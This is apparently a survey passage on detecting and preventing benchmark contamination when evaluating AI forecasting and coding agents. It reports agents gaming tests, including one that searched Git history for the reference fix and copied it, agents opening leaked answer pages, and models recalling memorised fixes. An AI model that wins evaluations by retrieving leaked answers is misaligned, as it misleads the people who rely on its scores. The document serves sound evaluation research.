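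The answers to training tasks often date from after the tasks, so it is easy to split the tasks wrongly. Suppose a team trains a forecasting system on an IdeaForecastBench episode with a cutoff of 1 March 2025, whose answers come from papers up to the end of June. If the team then tests the system on an episode with a cutoff of 1 April, the system has already trained on three months of the test's answers. The first safe monthly cutoff for a test episode is 1 July. Li and colleagues state that they still need to verify this separation for the forecasting system they trained.

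ActLim-Bench had the same problem, since a follow-up to a training paper from 2022 might also be a test paper from 2024. Zhao and colleagues therefore didn't allow any paper to appear in more than one group, whatever its role, which removed 2,158 examples.

A test set can be newer than the fine-tuning data and still much older than the underlying model. In *LLM4Impact*, Cao, Flicke and colleagues (2026) predict how many citations a paper will receive. They train on papers from 2005 to 2017 and test on "fresh" papers from 2018 to 2020. This split tests whether a method still works when citation habits change, but it cannot rule out contamination, because the language model inside their system may have been trained on text about those papers and their later influence. Cao and colleagues reply that language models without fine-tuning made the worst predictions of all the methods, and so cannot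 have memorized the citation counts. That argument is weak because a poor score before fine-tuning does not show that a model lacks useful knowledge. GPT-4.1 was also close to chance on Wen and colleagues' task before it was fine-tuned.

### A complete design and its gaps

Wen and colleagues took most of these precautions. They paired ideas only if the same paper had compared them, so both had been tested under the same conditions, and they dropped ties and any pair with results on fewer than three benchmarks. They split the pairs at GPT-4.1's stated cutoff, using 6,000 older pairs for training and 1,585 newer ones for testing. Students checked the test pairs against the original papers, and the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5% over four rounds of cross-checking. The system could look up related papers, but only those from before the split date.

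A pair could enter the test set if at least one of its two ideas was newer than June 2024, so the other could be old and famous. Knowing an old method well is legitimate expertise, but it also creates a shortcut. A model that recognises only one of the ideas can guess that the other is newer and therefore probably performs better, since authors usually publish new methods that beat the old ones.

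Wen and colleagues tested whether the system simply preferred newer ideas. They divided the test pairs into those the newer idea won, those the older idea won, and those whose ideas appeared within three months of each other. Accuracy changed little across the groups, whereas a system that simply preferred newer ideas would have failed on the pairs the older idea won. This is better evidence than GPT-3.5-turbo's small gain from the same training, which Wen and colleagues take as a sign that the data contain no easy shortcut. GPT-3.5-turbo has a much earlier cutoff, so it would have recognised far fewer of the older ideas and could not often have used that recognition to pick the newer one.

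A more serious gap is that Wen and colleagues do not say whether they date an idea by its first preprint or by its conference. One of their sources is CVPR, a computer vision conference. A paper presented there in mid-June 2024 would count as new by its conference date, although its authors had submitted it the previous November and might have posted the results online soon afterwards.

Models that had not been fine-tuned scored near chance, which makes it less likely that GPT-4.1 had memorised such results but does not rule it out. The training pairs were all older than the cutoff, so GPT-4.1's pretraining data may have included their outcomes. Fine-tuning on these pairs could have trained the model to use memorised results that it had not used before. Wen and colleagues could test this by dating every pair by its first preprint and comparing the system's accuracy on pairs from before and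 after June 2024.

Their check on unpublished work avoids the dating problem because nobody had put the ideas online. It uses 35 ideas from an earlier study, half from an AI system and half from human experts. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. After removing ties, Wen and colleagues had 33 pairs, and their system was right on 21 of them (63.6%). This is the study's evidence least open to contamination, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 78%, which includes both the 50% expected from guessing and the 77% of the main test. The ideas were also all about new ways of prompting language models, a much narrower subject than the main test covered.

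### How many tasks a split needs

When a model answers *n* independent tasks with accuracy *p*, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

At 50% accuracy, the margin of error on 100 tasks is about 10 points either way, and halving it takes four times as many tasks. For the 1,585 pairs in Wen and colleagues' main test, the margin is about 2 points.

Comparing two groups of tasks takes many more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d* at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about

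*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

tasks in each group. For accuracies near 50% and a difference of 5 points, that is 7.84 × 0.5/0.0025, or roughly 1,570 per group. A 10-point difference needs about 390 per group, and a 2-point difference about 9,800.

By this standard Wen and colleagues have enough new pairs to detect a 5-point drop, but no older pairs to compare them with, because the model trained on all of those. To measure post-cutoff decay in a fine-tuned system, an evaluator also has to keep some older tasks out of the training set. Cao and colleagues reserved 400,000 older papers for testing, alongside 500,000 newer ones.

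Small samples also weaken comparisons between a system and people. On 45 pairs about language processing, the system of Wen and colleagues was right 64.4% of the time, and the majority vote of five experts was right 48.9% of the time. If the two results came from separate samples, the margin of error on this 15.6-point difference would be about 20 points. The true margin of error may be smaller because the system and the experts judged the same pairs, but 45 pairs are too few to support the paper's description of the difference as "a large margin".

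Evaluators usually have many more older tasks than new ones, but adding older tasks helps only up to a point. With 10,000 older tasks, an evaluator would still need about 850 new ones to detect a 5-point difference. Even with an unlimited supply of older tasks, the evaluator would need at least 785 new ones.

These figures hold only if the tasks are independent, but tasks from the same paper, repository or topic tend to succeed or fail together. In IdeaForecastBench, one target paper can count in up to four monthly windows. Li and colleagues allow for some of this by resampling whole topics when they calculate their intervals. GPT-4.1's best success rate was 75.6%, with an interval from 69.6% to 81.4%. If the 624 episodes had been independent, the interval would have been a little over half as wide, so they carry about as much information as 200 independent tasks.

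A later split date is safer but leaves fewer tasks. The next table shows the effect for a hypothetical benchmark that collects 150 independent tasks a month for a year after a model's stated cutoff. It assumes an equal number of older tasks and accuracies near 50%.

| Start of the test period | New tasks left | Smallest difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Stated cutoff | 1,800 | 4.7 points |
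| Two months later | 1,500 | 5.1 points |
| Model's release, four months after the cutoff | 1,200 | 5.7 points |
| Ten months after the cutoff | 300 | 11.4 points |

Waiting for the release date discards a third of the new tasks but raises the smallest detectable difference by only one point, so an evaluator with a steady supply of tasks can usually choose this safer date. The loss becomes serious when the model is so recent that only a month or two of new material exists. RATIO came close to this limit even though it drew on computer science papers from all of a large academic database. In just over four months of test papers, Sharon and Hope found 1,410 examples of their rarest task, and only 584 remained after they removed the unclear ones.

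## Preventing leaks through search, files and version history during the test

A temporal split does not prevent search-time contamination, in which an agent finds the answer during the test. Suppose a model's training data ends in December 2025 and an evaluator tests it in July 2026 on a paper published in March 2026. The paper is new to the model, but if the model has a browser, it can find the paper in one search, along with its code and any online discussion of its results.

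### How often agents find the answers

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), a study from the data company Scale AI, defines the problem as retrieving a page that contains clues to an answer because it derives from the test itself. This covers a copy of the benchmark on another website, but not an original paper that reports the result a model is supposed to predict. For tests built from papers, that paper is at least as big a worry.

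Han and colleagues ran three search agents from Perplexity on three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 hard questions written by experts), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They logged every web address the agents retrieved and counted a question as contaminated if an address contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name. Some users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, had uploaded unprotected copies of these benchmarks with the answers.

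The agents retrieved such copies for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1% in SimpleQA and 2% to 4% in GPQA. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran the contaminated questions, accuracy on them fell by about 15 points. Since few questions were affected, a total score would fall by only about half a point (3.4% of 15 points).

That figure covers only copies with recognisable names on one website. The check was also crude. For Humanity's Last Exam, it looked for the letters "hle", which also occur in "athlete". Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their search tools could not read the site's dataset previews. A contamination rate therefore depends on the search tool as well as the benchmark.

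*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* examined both the addresses and the text of retrieved pages on six medical benchmarks. An open agent, Tongyi Deep Research, found pages with the answers to almost a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a set taken from Indian medical entrance exams. On those questions, its provisional answers were right 19% of the time before it read such a page and 79% afterwards. Pages that contained the question or its source article but not the answer gave no consistent benefit. The study estimates that contamination inflated total scores by up to 4%.

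Frequent leaks do not always raise a score much. Google's Gemini Deep Research scored 99% on 100 questions from MedQA, a medical licensing question set, and for 60 of them it opened pages containing both the question and the answer. It scored 97% with search switched off, so the leaks added at most about two points.

Another agent, Valyu, seems to search curated sources such as PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. It found none of the MedQA answers, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. Restricting an agent to the scientific literature therefore does not prevent leaks when the benchmark was made from that literature.

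### Search limited by date

An evaluator can instead let the agent search only for pages from before a chosen date. A search engine keeps an estimated date for each page, and the filter removes pages with later dates. But the agent opens the current version of each remaining page, which may include changes made after the chosen date.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways later information can get past a search engine's date filter. Publishers update pages without changing the stated date, sidebars and comments show recent material next to old articles, and search engines sometimes record the wrong date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January through September of that year. One result was dated 14 January but highlighted the prize,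 which the Nobel committee announced in October.

Search rankings can also reveal later events, even when every page predates the cutoff. A search for "jan 6" limited to before 2020 returned an article on the mechanics of the US Electoral College, a connection few people would have made before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently listed the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. Paleka and colleagues consider these rankings strong hints rather than proof, since nobody can rerun the 2018 search engine. The same effect could spoil a test that asks which of several 2023 papers became influential, because a modern search engine may list the influential ones first. Wen and colleagues searched only dated papers, which avoids news sidebars but not necessarily this problem.

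El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often date filters fail. They took 393 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus, set the filter to the day each question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question. A language model graded the pages for information from after that day, agreeing exactly with human graders on 76% of a sample of 134. At least one page gave the answer directly for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

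In one case the filter returned a missile-tracking page first published in 2017, which its owners had kept updating until 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A page can also leak an answer through what it leaves out. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war, which gave away the answer to a question about whether one would start by 2024.

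El Lahib and colleagues then had a model forecast 93 of the questions, all from 2025 and with at least one page that revealed the answer. They scored it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with only clean pages and 0.108 with only the pages that leaked strongly. An ordinary test would show less inflation, because the agent would have to find the few leaking pages among dozens of clean ones, and many questions would have no such page. But the clean pages barely improved the forecasts, so any improvement from search on these questions would have come mostly from the leaks.

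Using questions from recent dates reduces leaks through search, because pages have had less time to change, but it doesn't eliminate them. About 46% of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

Each remedy that Paleka and colleagues consider makes the search less realistic or less useful. Discarding pages that mention later events also discards articles whose original text might have misled the forecaster, so it can make the forecaster look better than it is. Allowing only Wikipedia and news sites with reliable dates narrows the evidence. Searching copies of pages saved at the time avoids later edits, but someone has to have saved them. To keep later events from influencing the ranking as well, the evaluator needs a simple word-matching search or a model from the period, and both may find much less.

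### Fixes left in a repository's history

Bug-fixing benchmarks usually supply each task in a container, a packaged copy of the project with everything needed to run it. The visible files date from just before the fix, but Git stores the project's history alongside them, and resetting the files to an earlier state does not delete the later commits. An agent that can run ordinary Git commands can display the reference fix without internet access.

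*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes one such run on bluemonday, a library that removes dangerous code from web pages. Before editing anything, the agent decided to look for the original fix in the version history. It searched for an issue number, found a commit containing the same change and copied it almost line for line.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) measured the effect on SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of 731 longer programming tasks whose public containers still held later commits. The researchers ran each model with the original containers and again after deleting everything later than the task's starting point. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by five of the models.

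| Model | Later history present | Later history deleted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9 | 56.6 | −3.3 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 58.6 | 57.5 | −1.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8 | 43.4 | −14.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5 | 50.6 | −6.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0 | 54.5 | +0.5 |

Most models' scores changed by about a point or less, because the models seldom looked at the history. The uneven losses changed the ranking, with Opus 4.6 dropping from third to eighth among the 13 closed models in the study.

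The instructions matter too. When the researchers told Qwen3.6 27B to consult the history before every edit, it solved 66.8% of the tasks, compared with 49.7% when it had normal instructions and the later commits were deleted. Some of this gain may be legitimate, since older commits can also help. Running the same instructions with the later commits deleted would have separated that help from the effect of the leak.

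It is easy to miss that later commits have been removed from only part of a benchmark. The software that built the containers for SWE-bench-Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, deleted later commits for Python projects but not for the others. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) tested eight models before and after correcting this. None improved, and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8 points. Each model had only one run per condition, so the smaller losses may be due to chance.

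Evaluators disagree about how much version history to delete. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* removes all of it by default, because it may contain an earlier fix for a bug that has come back. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) treats history as a legitimate tool and recommends training agents to find relevant commits and compare old code with new. Deleting only the commits made after the task's date is the better default, because a programmer working on that date would have had the earlier ones, and finding an old fix in them is part of the job. Deleting all history makes sense only for a test of repair from the code alone.

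Cleaning the version history does not help if the agent can download a newer release of the project that contains the fix. The evaluator also has to block internet access or offer only package versions from before the task's date.

### Blocked sites and log checks

Cutting off the internet is harder to justify when the task is to rebuild a paper's method, because researchers normally download datasets, install packages and read documentation to do this. PaperBench therefore allows internet access but bans a list of sites for each paper, including those with the authors' own code or any other replication found online. The human experts who attempted the same papers had to avoid the same sites.

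The benchmark forbids agents from using the listed sites but does not block access to them. After each run, a program searches the agent's log for the listed addresses and passes any matches, with the surrounding lines, to a person. Starace and colleagues found violations in 10 of 646 runs and gave those runs a score of zero. The true number may be higher because the program would miss copies of the forbidden code on unlisted sites. The list also needs updating because people can publish new replications at any time, particularly of papers in a well-known benchmark.

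Log checks can underestimate how much a leak inflates scores. In the SWE-Bench-Pro experiment, a log search found that Opus 4.6 had displayed the exact commit with the fix and solved the task in 4.7% of all tasks, but deleting later history lowered its score by 6.9 points. The search did not cover merges, later releases or general listings of the history, where an agent can see the same change. For GPT-5.4, the log count was higher than the drop in score (5.3% against 3.3 points), presumably because the model could have solved some of those tasks without the leak. Comparing scores with the leak open and closed measures inflation better than logs do, but logs are better for finding out how a leak happened.

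Han and colleagues recommend blocking known sites, searching retrieved pages for the wording of the questions, and having both models and people read the logs. Commercial research agents often show only a final report and a list of sources, which makes many of these checks impossible. Publishing complete logs lets outsiders look for leaks, but it also puts the questions and answers back on the web, where later agents can find them.

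### Evidence frozen at one date

*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of forecasts about research, has the strictest design. It collects evidence up to a date *t₀*, poses questions whose answers become known only after that date, and takes the answers from data collected at a later date, *t₁*. In one task, a model sees four papers from the same 2025 language-processing conference and predicts which will have the most citations. In others, it predicts a paper's award level or the field a professor will work in next.

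An agent works offline with a fixed set of read-only files, a command line, Python and a text editor. It cannot search the web, so any benefit from the tools must come from better use of the same files. Agents scored about 10 points higher than direct answers on the citation tasks and gained almost nothing on awards. On the tasks about professors, accuracy rose from near zero to about two thirds.

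This control makes the test less realistic, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, because real researchers and their AI assistants can look things up. The files also must not contain information from after the cutoff date, *t₀*. Ye and colleagues set *t₀* at January 2025 for most models, but they write in their main text that the citation counts supplied as evidence date from October 2025. If that is right, the agents could see which older papers and topics had attracted attention during the months they were supposed to forecast. The files on professors include keywords that a language model wrote from each person's earlier papers. If that model's training data covered their later work, the keywords could reflect it.

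An offline environment also cannot remove knowledge held in the model's weights. Ye and colleagues rely on stated cutoffs to address this, and they use a later *t₀* only for GPT-5.2, September 2025. But they also test Claude Haiku 4.5, whose training data runs to July 2025 according to Anthropic, so it could have read papers and award announcements from NAACL 2025, held that spring. GPT-5.2 could also know the award results despite its later *t₀*, because both NAACL and ACL, the other main source of test papers, had announced their 2025 winners by September.

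## Checking whether a model has already seen the tasks

A temporal split relies on dates, which can be wrong, so an evaluator should also look for direct signs that the tasks were in the model's training data. Evaluators rarely do this. Kadam reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving AI-written code and found that few dealt with contamination at all. The possible checks depend on whether the evaluator has access to the training data, to the probabilities the model assigns to words, or only to its answers.

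### Searching the training data

An evaluator who has the training data can search it for the tasks. The usual method looks for shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens. In a typical search, *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, indexed the text of 208 benchmarks and scanned every training document for a shared 8-gram. The highest match rate in any part of the data was 0.026% of documents.

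That figure is the share of documents that match, which is a poor guide to the share of tasks that leaked. In a corpus of a billion documents, even 0.01% is 100,000 documents, enough to hold a whole benchmark many times over. The developers also removed matches only for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results. Anyone who tests the models on one of the other 190 should assume that any leaked items are still in the corpus.

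N-gram search misses reworded text. The title of one SWE-bench Verified issue, "ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None", has ten words and so contains three eight-word sequences. A blog post about the same bug might say that logging in without a username still hits the database, which shares none of those sequences. *K2-Horizon* says that its search cannot find paraphrased or translated items, and *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), on a training corpus in 36 languages, notes that translated items can still raise scores.

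*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched training data for benchmark problems by meaning. It used numerical representations of content to find the 100 training texts most similar to each problem, then checked whether any posed the same problem. All the Olmo training datasets it examined contained such duplicates of problems from MBPP, a coding test. Standard filters removed few of them.

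For research tasks, searching for the wrong text is a bigger danger than missing reworded copies. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* publishes search results for eight open corpora, mostly web crawls. It found at most 0.2% of SWE-bench's tasks in any one corpus, compared with 9% to 28% of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. But *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that 78.9% of the reference fixes in SWE-bench Verified are in The Stack v2, a public collection of code for training models. Both results can be right, because people who submit a benchmark to the monitoring system are asked for its questions or passages, not its answers.

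A clean result for one corpus is also weak evidence that the next one is clean. The monitoring system found 0.7% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in one 2025 web crawl, 74.2% in the next, and 7.3% in the one after that.

### Membership inference and the date trap

Few developers let outsiders search their training data, but if a model's token probabilities are available, an evaluator can try membership inference, which means guessing from those probabilities whether a text was in the training data. The simplest version averages the log-probabilities of the text's tokens and labels the text "seen" if the average is above a threshold. Some texts are easy to predict even for a model that wasn't trained on them, so other versions adjust for difficulty, for example by comparing the model's probabilities with those of a second model.

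To set the threshold and measure the method's accuracy, researchers need texts they know a model has seen and texts they know it has not. When a model's training data is secret, they have often treated old texts as seen and new texts as unseen. A method can then score well just by telling old texts from new.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, compared the best published methods with "blind" classifiers, which never consult the model, on eight datasets. One of these, WikiMIA, takes its seen texts from Wikipedia pages on events before 2017 and its unseen texts from pages on events after the start of 2023. The best published method identified 43.2% of the seen texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the unseen ones. At the same false-positive rate, a rule that flagged a text if all its dates were before 2023 identified 52.3%,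 and a classifier that only counted words identified 94.7%.

The blind classifiers scored higher than the other methods on all eight datasets. The next table gives the results for WikiMIA and three datasets made from arXiv papers. One row uses AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen seen text above a randomly chosen unseen one, and guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

| Seen texts | Unseen texts | Measure | Best published method | Blind classifier |
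|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, before 2017 | Wikipedia, from 2023 | Seen texts found at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| arXiv, before July 2020 | arXiv, August 2020 | AUROC | 74.5% | 75.3% |
| arXiv, all before March 2023 | arXiv, March 2023 | Seen texts found at 1% false alarms | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, February 2023 | arXiv, March 2023 | Seen texts found at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |

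For the third row, the blind rule flagged any paper that cited only work from before 2022. Even papers from neighbouring months differ. Those from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as February's to contain the term "GPT-4" or a file label for a conference with a March deadline. Comparing neighbouring months removes most of the date clue, but the published method then found only 2.5% of the texts the model had seen, compared with 1% by guessing.

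The pre-cutoff and post-cutoff items in a temporal split differ in age as well as in whether they could have been in the model's training data. A membership test that separates the two groups may therefore be detecting only which papers are older.

*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeats its whole check for prior exposure with a second model that trained on none of the suspect data, and counts only the accuracy above what the second model achieves. For research tasks, the second model could be one released before the oldest task.

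Membership inference, which tries to detect whether a model trained on a given text, can also be tested by choosing at random what the model trains on. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of Hubble models with 8 billion parameters each. Both models in a pair trained on the same general text, but one also trained on randomly chosen test items, each inserted between 1 and 256 times. Because the choice was random, a method can't use dates to identify the inserted items. Several standard methods had an AUROC of only 52% to 56% for items inserted once, 66% to 79% for items inserted 16 times, and at least 97% for items inserted 64 times or more. Membership inference therefore works on text that appeared many times in training, but it barely beats guessing on text that appeared once, which is the more likely situation for an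 obscure paper.

Short code fixes are even harder to check. Wu and colleagues tried four membership methods on SWE-bench Verified with three open models whose training code is public, and the results were close to guessing. One fix replaces "1" with "right" in a single line, and the methods gave almost the same score to the code before and after the change.

### The order test

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, test for contamination without relying on dates, by comparing a benchmark's original task order with other orders of the same tasks. Many benchmarks list their tasks in an arbitrary order. A model that has never trained on the benchmark's file should not assign that order a higher probability than any other, whereas a model that has memorised part of the file should.

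The evaluator joins the tasks into one long text in the published order and records the log-probability that the model assigns to it. The next step is to shuffle the tasks *m* times and do the same for each shuffled version. The p-value is

*p* = (1 + number of shuffled versions more probable than the published order) / (*m* + 1).

If the published order scores higher than all 99 shuffled versions, *p* is 1/100. A model that had not seen the file would produce a result this extreme only 1% of the time.

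This version of the test is slow, because every shuffle means running the whole benchmark through the model again, and *p* can never fall below 1/(*m* + 1). Oren and colleagues therefore cut the benchmark into blocks of neighbouring tasks and compute for each block

*sᵢ* = log-probability of the published order − average log-probability of the shuffled orders.

A t-test then checks whether the average of the *sᵢ* is above zero. On one of the benchmarks tested, the p-value was about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The simpler test would have needed about 100 billion shuffles to reach a p-value that low.

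To try the test, researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten benchmarks of roughly 1,000 examples each. The test detected every benchmark inserted at least 10 times, and sometimes one inserted only twice. It found little sign of contamination in four public models.

A positive result is stronger evidence than one from ordinary membership inference, because the false-alarm rate is known in advance. That rate holds only if the published order is arbitrary. A bug-fixing benchmark that lists its tasks by project and date has a natural order, to which a model might assign a higher probability even if it has never seen the benchmark. Benchmark builders can prevent this by shuffling the tasks once before release.

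The test's main weakness for research tasks is that it detects only training on the benchmark's own file. A model trained on the source papers separately, before the benchmark existed, could produce every answer and still assign no higher probability to the file's task order than to any other.

### Asking the model what it remembers

Users of closed models often see only the model's text output. They can use a recall probe, a prompt that tests whether the model can reproduce details of a task it was not shown in the prompt. The best-known example is OpenAI's February 2026 study of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI later decided to stop reporting scores on that benchmark.

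OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff had judged almost impossible. One was the Django task with the unmentioned "edit_only" parameter, which the model seemed to have gotten from the release notes.

For the wider study, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task in the benchmark. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, description, reference fix and tests, then had 15 turns to draw out task-specific details. It could change the instructions, the question and the opening words of the target model's answer, and could adapt its approach after each reply. A judge model rated every reply for contamination, from "none" to "strong". For the strong cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and OpenAI staff reviewed the published examples by hand.

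All three models tested reproduced details of the fixes. Given part of a Django issue's title, GPT-5.2 named the right class and method and wrote out the condition that the fix had added. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled the four lines that a fix to Astropy, an astronomy library, had removed, and quoted the comment above them word for word. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identifier and returned the gist of the issue and the exact change to a pattern for checking usernames.

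The Gemini example is the most convincing because an identifier such as "django__django-11099" contains nothing to reason from. The GPT-5.2 example is weaker because any programmer could guess part of the fix from the hint that the program should not query the database when the username is missing. The model's check for a missing password is better evidence, since that was not in the hint. None of the examples proves that the models trained on the benchmark itself, since the fixes are also in the projects' public code, but which source they trained on makes no difference to the validity of a score.

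The study proves that some tasks leaked but not how many, because OpenAI published no rate. It also doesn't describe a control group of tasks too new for the models to have seen. A questioner that has the answer and 15 attempts will sometimes lead the target model to it, and only a control group would show how often the second judge fails to catch this. OpenAI ran the same procedure on SWE-bench Pro, where strong cases were much rarer and no model reproduced a complete fix, so the method does not flag everything it tests.

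*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports leakage rates for the same benchmark. Human experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, from broad to specific, and compared the replies with the hidden fix and tests. For every model, they found evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks. But that figure includes tasks where the model only named an affected file or function or described the idea of the repair, which someone who knows Django well could often do from a partial description. The safer figure is the more than 18% of tasks on which the models recalled concrete parts of the fix or the tests.

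### Hiding or disguising what a task needs

Another approach is to withhold information that a model would need if it hadn't seen the task, and check whether it still succeeds. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Moghaddam gave models only the text of an issue and asked which file contained the bug. Accuracy reached 76% on SWE-bench Verified, but no more than 53% on tasks from projects outside SWE-bench.

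The 53% shows how much a model can do without having seen the benchmark, since issue texts often mention modules or error messages that point to a file. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 251 attempted fixes from the original SWE-bench, which found that about a third of the issues even contained the complete solution. The gap of 23 points may mean that models have seen the benchmark, but it compares the best results on two different sets of projects, and a model may know the layout of Django's files simply because Django is famous.

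Chen, Yang and colleagues disguised the projects by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, reordering functions within files, and rewriting the code near each bug without changing its behaviour. Django's "QuerySet", for example, could become "LedgerSuite". A translation layer let the agents work with the new names while the original program ran underneath. Together, the changes lowered the share of tasks solved by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across four models, and renaming had the largest effect.

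Strange names could make a task harder even for someone who had never seen the project. To test this, the researchers disguised tasks from another benchmark, all created after the models' release. The agents took more steps on the disguised tasks but solved about as many as before. Familiarity, rather than the disguise alone, therefore probably explains the drop on SWE-bench Verified. But this may be general familiarity with well-known projects, which isn't contamination by the standard of Angulo and colleagues.

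### BenchChecker

The method of Wu and colleagues also needs only a model's text output, together with its training cutoff and the public history of each project. It has two stages. In the first, the researchers look for snippets that recur within a repository and contain a word that is rare elsewhere and hard to infer from the context. They show the model the code before that word and count a hit if it supplies the word. If a model that had never seen the repository would score a hit with probability *P₀*, the probability of at least *k* hits in *n* tries is

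*p* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *P₀ⁱ* (1 − *P₀*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* tries out of *n*. A small *p* suggests that the repository was in the training data.

The result depends heavily on *P₀*. Ten hits in 50 tries give *p* = 0.025 if *P₀* is 0.1, but 0.56 if it is 0.2. When the researchers tuned the method, a *P₀* of about 0.08 worked best for Python and 0.2 for Java, whose code is more repetitive. The formula also treats the tries as independent, which is only roughly true of snippets from one project.

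The second stage checks, without querying the model, whether a bug's fix was still present in the last version of the project before the model's cutoff. On SWE-bench Verified, the first stage flagged every repository for every closed model, so whether a task was flagged depended entirely on dates and code history. Removing the flagged tasks lowered the scores of the ten leading systems by 5% to 12% of their original values. For bugs that take a programmer one to four hours to fix, most of the drops were above 20%, which the researchers take as a sign that models rely more on memory when bugs are hard. But the top system's score on these bugs dropped from 19 of 42 tasks to 9 of 25, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

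Wu and colleagues also applied the first stage to RepoBench, a code-completion benchmark, using 580 repositories created between October and December 2023. These should have been new, or nearly so, to the three models tested. The method flagged 68 repositories for GPT-4o, 78 for CodeLlama-34B and 82 for DeepSeekCoderV2-Lite, all at *p* < 0.05. If the models had seen none of the repositories and the p-values were well calibrated, the method would still flag about 29 (5%) by chance. The excess is therefore 39 to 53 repositories, or 7% to 9% of the total, whereas the researchers say "approximately 15%" show strong signs of memorisation.

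This calculation assumes that p-values from unseen repositories are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but about half of the repositories (278 to 292) had a *p* of exactly 1.0, which the formula gives when a model scores no hits. One possible reason is that many repositories offered only a few usable snippets. With seven tries and a *P₀* of 0.1, a model would score no hits 48% of the time and would need three hits to get below 0.05. Chance would then flag only 2.6% of repositories, or about 15, so the true excess over chance would be larger than calculated.

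The other possible reason is that some repositories consist mostly of unusual code and others mostly of standard templates. Using a single *P₀* for both kinds would produce too many p-values at each extreme even if the models had seen none of the code. The researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by running the test on repositories created after each model's release and plotting the p-values.

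Their controlled tests support the second explanation to some extent. Among 100 repositories that were certainly newer than the training data, the first stage wrongly flagged between 0% and 30%, depending on the benchmark and model. About nine in ten of these false alarms involved code that the new repository had copied from an older one. The same happened in RepoBench, where one repository flagged for all three models was a bundle of Java teaching projects similar to one that had been on GitHub since 2018. In such cases the model had probably seen the code, although the repository was new.

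### What a clean probe proves

*IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads a research problem taken from a 2026 paper and proposes a solution. The system can search only papers from before 1 January 2026, but its language models may have trained on later ones. To check, the researchers gave five models the titles of 10 of the later papers, chosen at random, and asked each model to describe the contents. None could, though it is easy to overrate a negative result like this.

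Suppose a model would recognise a share *q* of all the papers. The probability that it recognises none of 10 random ones is (1 − *q*)¹⁰. This falls to 5% when

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

The result is therefore compatible, at the 95% level, with a model that recognises up to 26% of the papers, or about 72 of the 277 in the final test set. The 50 queries do not lower this limit, because each model answered questions about only 10 papers, and one model's failure to recognise a paper is weak evidence about whether another model would.

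| Random papers probed, none recalled | Highest share still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

These limits are one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval, like the one for Gloire and Mitra's audit of earlier paper versions, would put the first limit at 31%. Liu and colleagues could have removed the sampling error by probing all 277 test papers, which would have taken 1,385 queries.

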